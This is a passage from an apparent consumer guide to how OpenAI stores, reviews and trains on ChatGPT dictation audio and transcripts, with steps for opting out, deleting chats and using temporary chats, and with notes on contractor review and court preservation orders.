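OpenAI can't train on audio by default, but it can train on transcripts from most personal accounts unless the user opts out. Wright argues that removing the 10-minute limit could be a "goldmine of training data for OpenAI", and supports this with OpenAI's sentence about audio, but the argument works better for transcripts.

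Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much extra speech the change will produce. Suppose a million people each dictate 10 more minutes a week and all share the text with OpenAI. OpenAI would receive 1.5 billion extra words a week, or 78 billion a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or roughly 11 trillion words. A year of extra dictation would be less than 1% of that.

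If 5% of the same people also shared their audio, they would provide about 433,000 hours of recordings a year. That is almost two-thirds of the 680,000 hours OpenAI used to train the original version of Whisper.

The recordings could also be unusually useful for training. When a user corrects "Newman" to "Nguyen" before sending, OpenAI could compare the clip with the corrected text and train a model on the correction. It hasn't said that it does this.

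The value of text also depends on its content. A person's long explanation of a real problem may be more useful for training a chatbot than another copy of a web page. But removing the limit adds only what people wouldn't otherwise have typed or dictated in shorter recordings. Audio could plausibly be a "goldmine" if many people choose to share it, but there is no public evidence that they do.

### Changing the settings

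Wright tells readers to turn off "Improve the model for everyone", which stops the sharing of both text and audio. People who are happy to share their text can turn off only audio sharing.

**To stop sharing audio only**, Guideflow's *how to stop chatgpt from using your audio recordings for model training* gives these steps:

1. Click the profile at the bottom left, then **Settings**.
2. Open **Data controls**, then **Improve the model for everyone**.
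3. Under "Voice mode", turn off **Include your audio recordings**.
4. Click **Done**.

The setting under the "Voice mode" heading covers dictation as well as ChatGPT Voice. OpenAI can still train on the transcript and still keeps the clip with the chat.

**To stop sharing text and audio on the web**, follow the first two steps, turn off **Improve the model for everyone** itself, and select **Done**. On a phone:

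1. Open the sidebar and tap the profile icon.
2. Select **Data controls**.
3. Turn off **Improve the model for everyone**.

The choice applies on every device for signed-in users, but people using ChatGPT without an account must make it separately in each browser. Parental controls may prevent a young person from changing it.

Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may let OpenAI train on the entire conversation. Someone who has dictated a private story may therefore want to avoid rating the reply. Despite the opt-out, OpenAI may also use content from some sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity.

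**To delete a chat**, the user opens its menu, selects **Delete** and confirms. This starts the 30-day period for both the clip and the transcript. Deleting the chat may not remove details that ChatGPT has saved to memory, which the user can check under **Settings > Personalization**.

**To use a temporary chat**, the user has to start it before dictating:

1. Open a new chat and select **Temporary**.
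2. Choose **Unpersonalized** to keep existing memories, custom instructions and plugins out of the conversation.
3. Dictate and send the message.

OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats or create memories from them, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Since August 2026, users have been able to save a temporary chat as a regular chat, so the usual training and retention settings then apply to all of it.

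Locking a chat, an option OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026, hides it from the ordinary chat list and from search until the user enters a PIN or unlocks it with their device. This protects the chat from someone who borrows the phone, but OpenAI keeps it for just as long and can still train on it if the settings allow. Archiving a chat doesn't affect retention or training either.

| Action | Training on audio | Training on text | How long OpenAI keeps them |
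|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off audio sharing | Stops for new recordings | No change | Text: no change; new clips: the exception for shared audio no longer applies |
| Turn off all sharing | Stops for new recordings | Stops for new chats, with the exceptions above | New clips: the exception for shared audio no longer applies; both still stay as long as the chat does |
| Delete the chat | OpenAI may keep detached clips | OpenAI may keep detached text | Up to 30 more days, with exceptions |
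| Use a temporary chat | None while it stays temporary | None while it stays temporary | Text: up to 30 days; audio: not stated |
| Lock or archive the chat | No change | No change | No change |

For most people who dictate personal messages, the best choice is to turn off all sharing once and then delete sensitive chats when they no longer need them. Opting out doesn't remove old recordings from storage, and people who only delete chats still leave later dictations open to training.

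None of these settings stops OpenAI from receiving the audio. For users concerned about the recording itself, keyboard dictation avoids sending one to OpenAI, and record mode deletes the audio after transcription.

### Work and school accounts

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its API. An organisation can choose to share its data where OpenAI offers that option.

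This default covers training but not storage. OpenAI's dictation rules give no shorter retention period for business audio, though a workspace may have its own policy for deleting chats. Employers may also be able to see employees' temporary chats, since eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve them through the Compliance API for 30 days, even if the workspace has a different retention period.

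How OpenAI handles dictated text depends more on the account than on the subject. An employee who dictates notes about a client into their own Plus account gets the consumer defaults, so OpenAI may train on the text. Using the wrong account became easier on 30 October 2026, when OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in its mobile apps. Each account has its own settings, so it helps to check which one is open before pressing the microphone icon.

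### People who read chats

OpenAI's staff and contractors can read some conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which included sensitive personal information. Reviewers could see entire conversations. One aim of the reviews was to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

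The project is named Lily, but *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) spells it "Lilly", so searching for only one spelling may miss some of the coverage.

OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows roughly where the person lives and what they have used ChatGPT for.

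OpenAI removes the personal information with a model called Privacy Filter. OpenAI says the model can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers. A long dictation gives it more chances to miss something. For example, if a 40-minute family story contained 50 identifying details and the filter caught 98% of them (both figures are assumptions), it would miss one on average.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication, Constantin reports, and afterwards pointed to a help page. Its current guidance for consumers is fairly clear. OpenAI says that authorised staff and service providers may access content for four purposes:

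- investigating abuse or a security incident;
- helping a user who has asked for support, or fixing a product problem;
- handling legal matters; and
- improving its models, unless the user has opted out.

Turning off "Improve the model for everyone" should therefore keep new chats out of reviews like Project Lily, but it doesn't rule out access for the other purposes. Turning off only audio sharing isn't enough, because contractors could still read the transcript. OpenAI also tells people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used".

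Cox describes contractors reading chats, not listening to dictation. But OpenAI's rules on access cover "user content" in general, so his account doesn't rule out people hearing the recordings.

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over the reviews. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Before the case could proceed on behalf of other users, the court would have to decide whether the two can represent them.

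In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. Constantin reads this to mean that OpenAI can't avoid the duty by hiding usernames from contractors. The ruling concerned a different organisation, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

### Court orders to keep or hand over chats

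The legal exception to the 30-day rule has already affected many ChatGPT users. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. At the time, OpenAI said it had to retain consumer chats while the order lasted, and that only a small legal and security team could access them.

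OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company returned to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep some data from April to September 2025, so a chat deleted in June 2025 may have been kept far longer than 30 days. The order should not delay the January 2027 deletion in the example above.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept dictated audio. The order concerned ChatGPT's output, which doesn't obviously include recordings of the user. But OpenAI warned on its dictation help page that recent legal developments might affect retention, so it may have kept some clips too.

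The publishers also wanted to examine chats, and in January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had fought the demand. It said in a public statement that it planned to add client-side encryption, which would scramble messages on the user's device so that even the company couldn't read them. It also planned to use automated safety checks and send only serious cases to a small team of people.

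Such encryption would be hard to combine with dictation that OpenAI transcribes on its own servers, because its models have to process the audio. The plan refers to messages, so it may not protect recordings.

Users who are in a lawsuit, or expect one, may have a legal duty to keep relevant chats. They should ask a lawyer before deleting any, because a court may treat the deletion as destroying evidence.

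### What the dictation rules leave unclear

The biggest gap in OpenAI's retention rule concerns dictation that the user never sends. The rule depends on a chat in the user's history, but someone who dictates into a new chat and then clears the message box may have no chat to delete. OpenAI has already received the audio by then, and it doesn't say whether it discards the clip immediately, after 30 days or at some other time.

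The same problem arises if the user cancels partway through, since Live Dictation has probably been sending sound all along.

Temporary chats don't fit the rule either, because they never enter the user's history. OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days. It would make sense to treat the clip the same way, but OpenAI doesn't mention dictated audio in its guidance on temporary chats.

OpenAI also doesn't explain what happens to the original transcript when the user edits it. If someone changes "my manager drinks" to "my manager is unreliable", the chat contains only the second version. OpenAI may keep the first version as text, and the audio clip still contains it.

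A user who is worried about an unsent recording can ask OpenAI to delete it through its Privacy Portal, giving the date and approximate time. They can also request an export of their data in ChatGPT's settings. If the export includes the recording, OpenAI still had it when it prepared the export, but a missing recording doesn't prove that OpenAI has deleted it.
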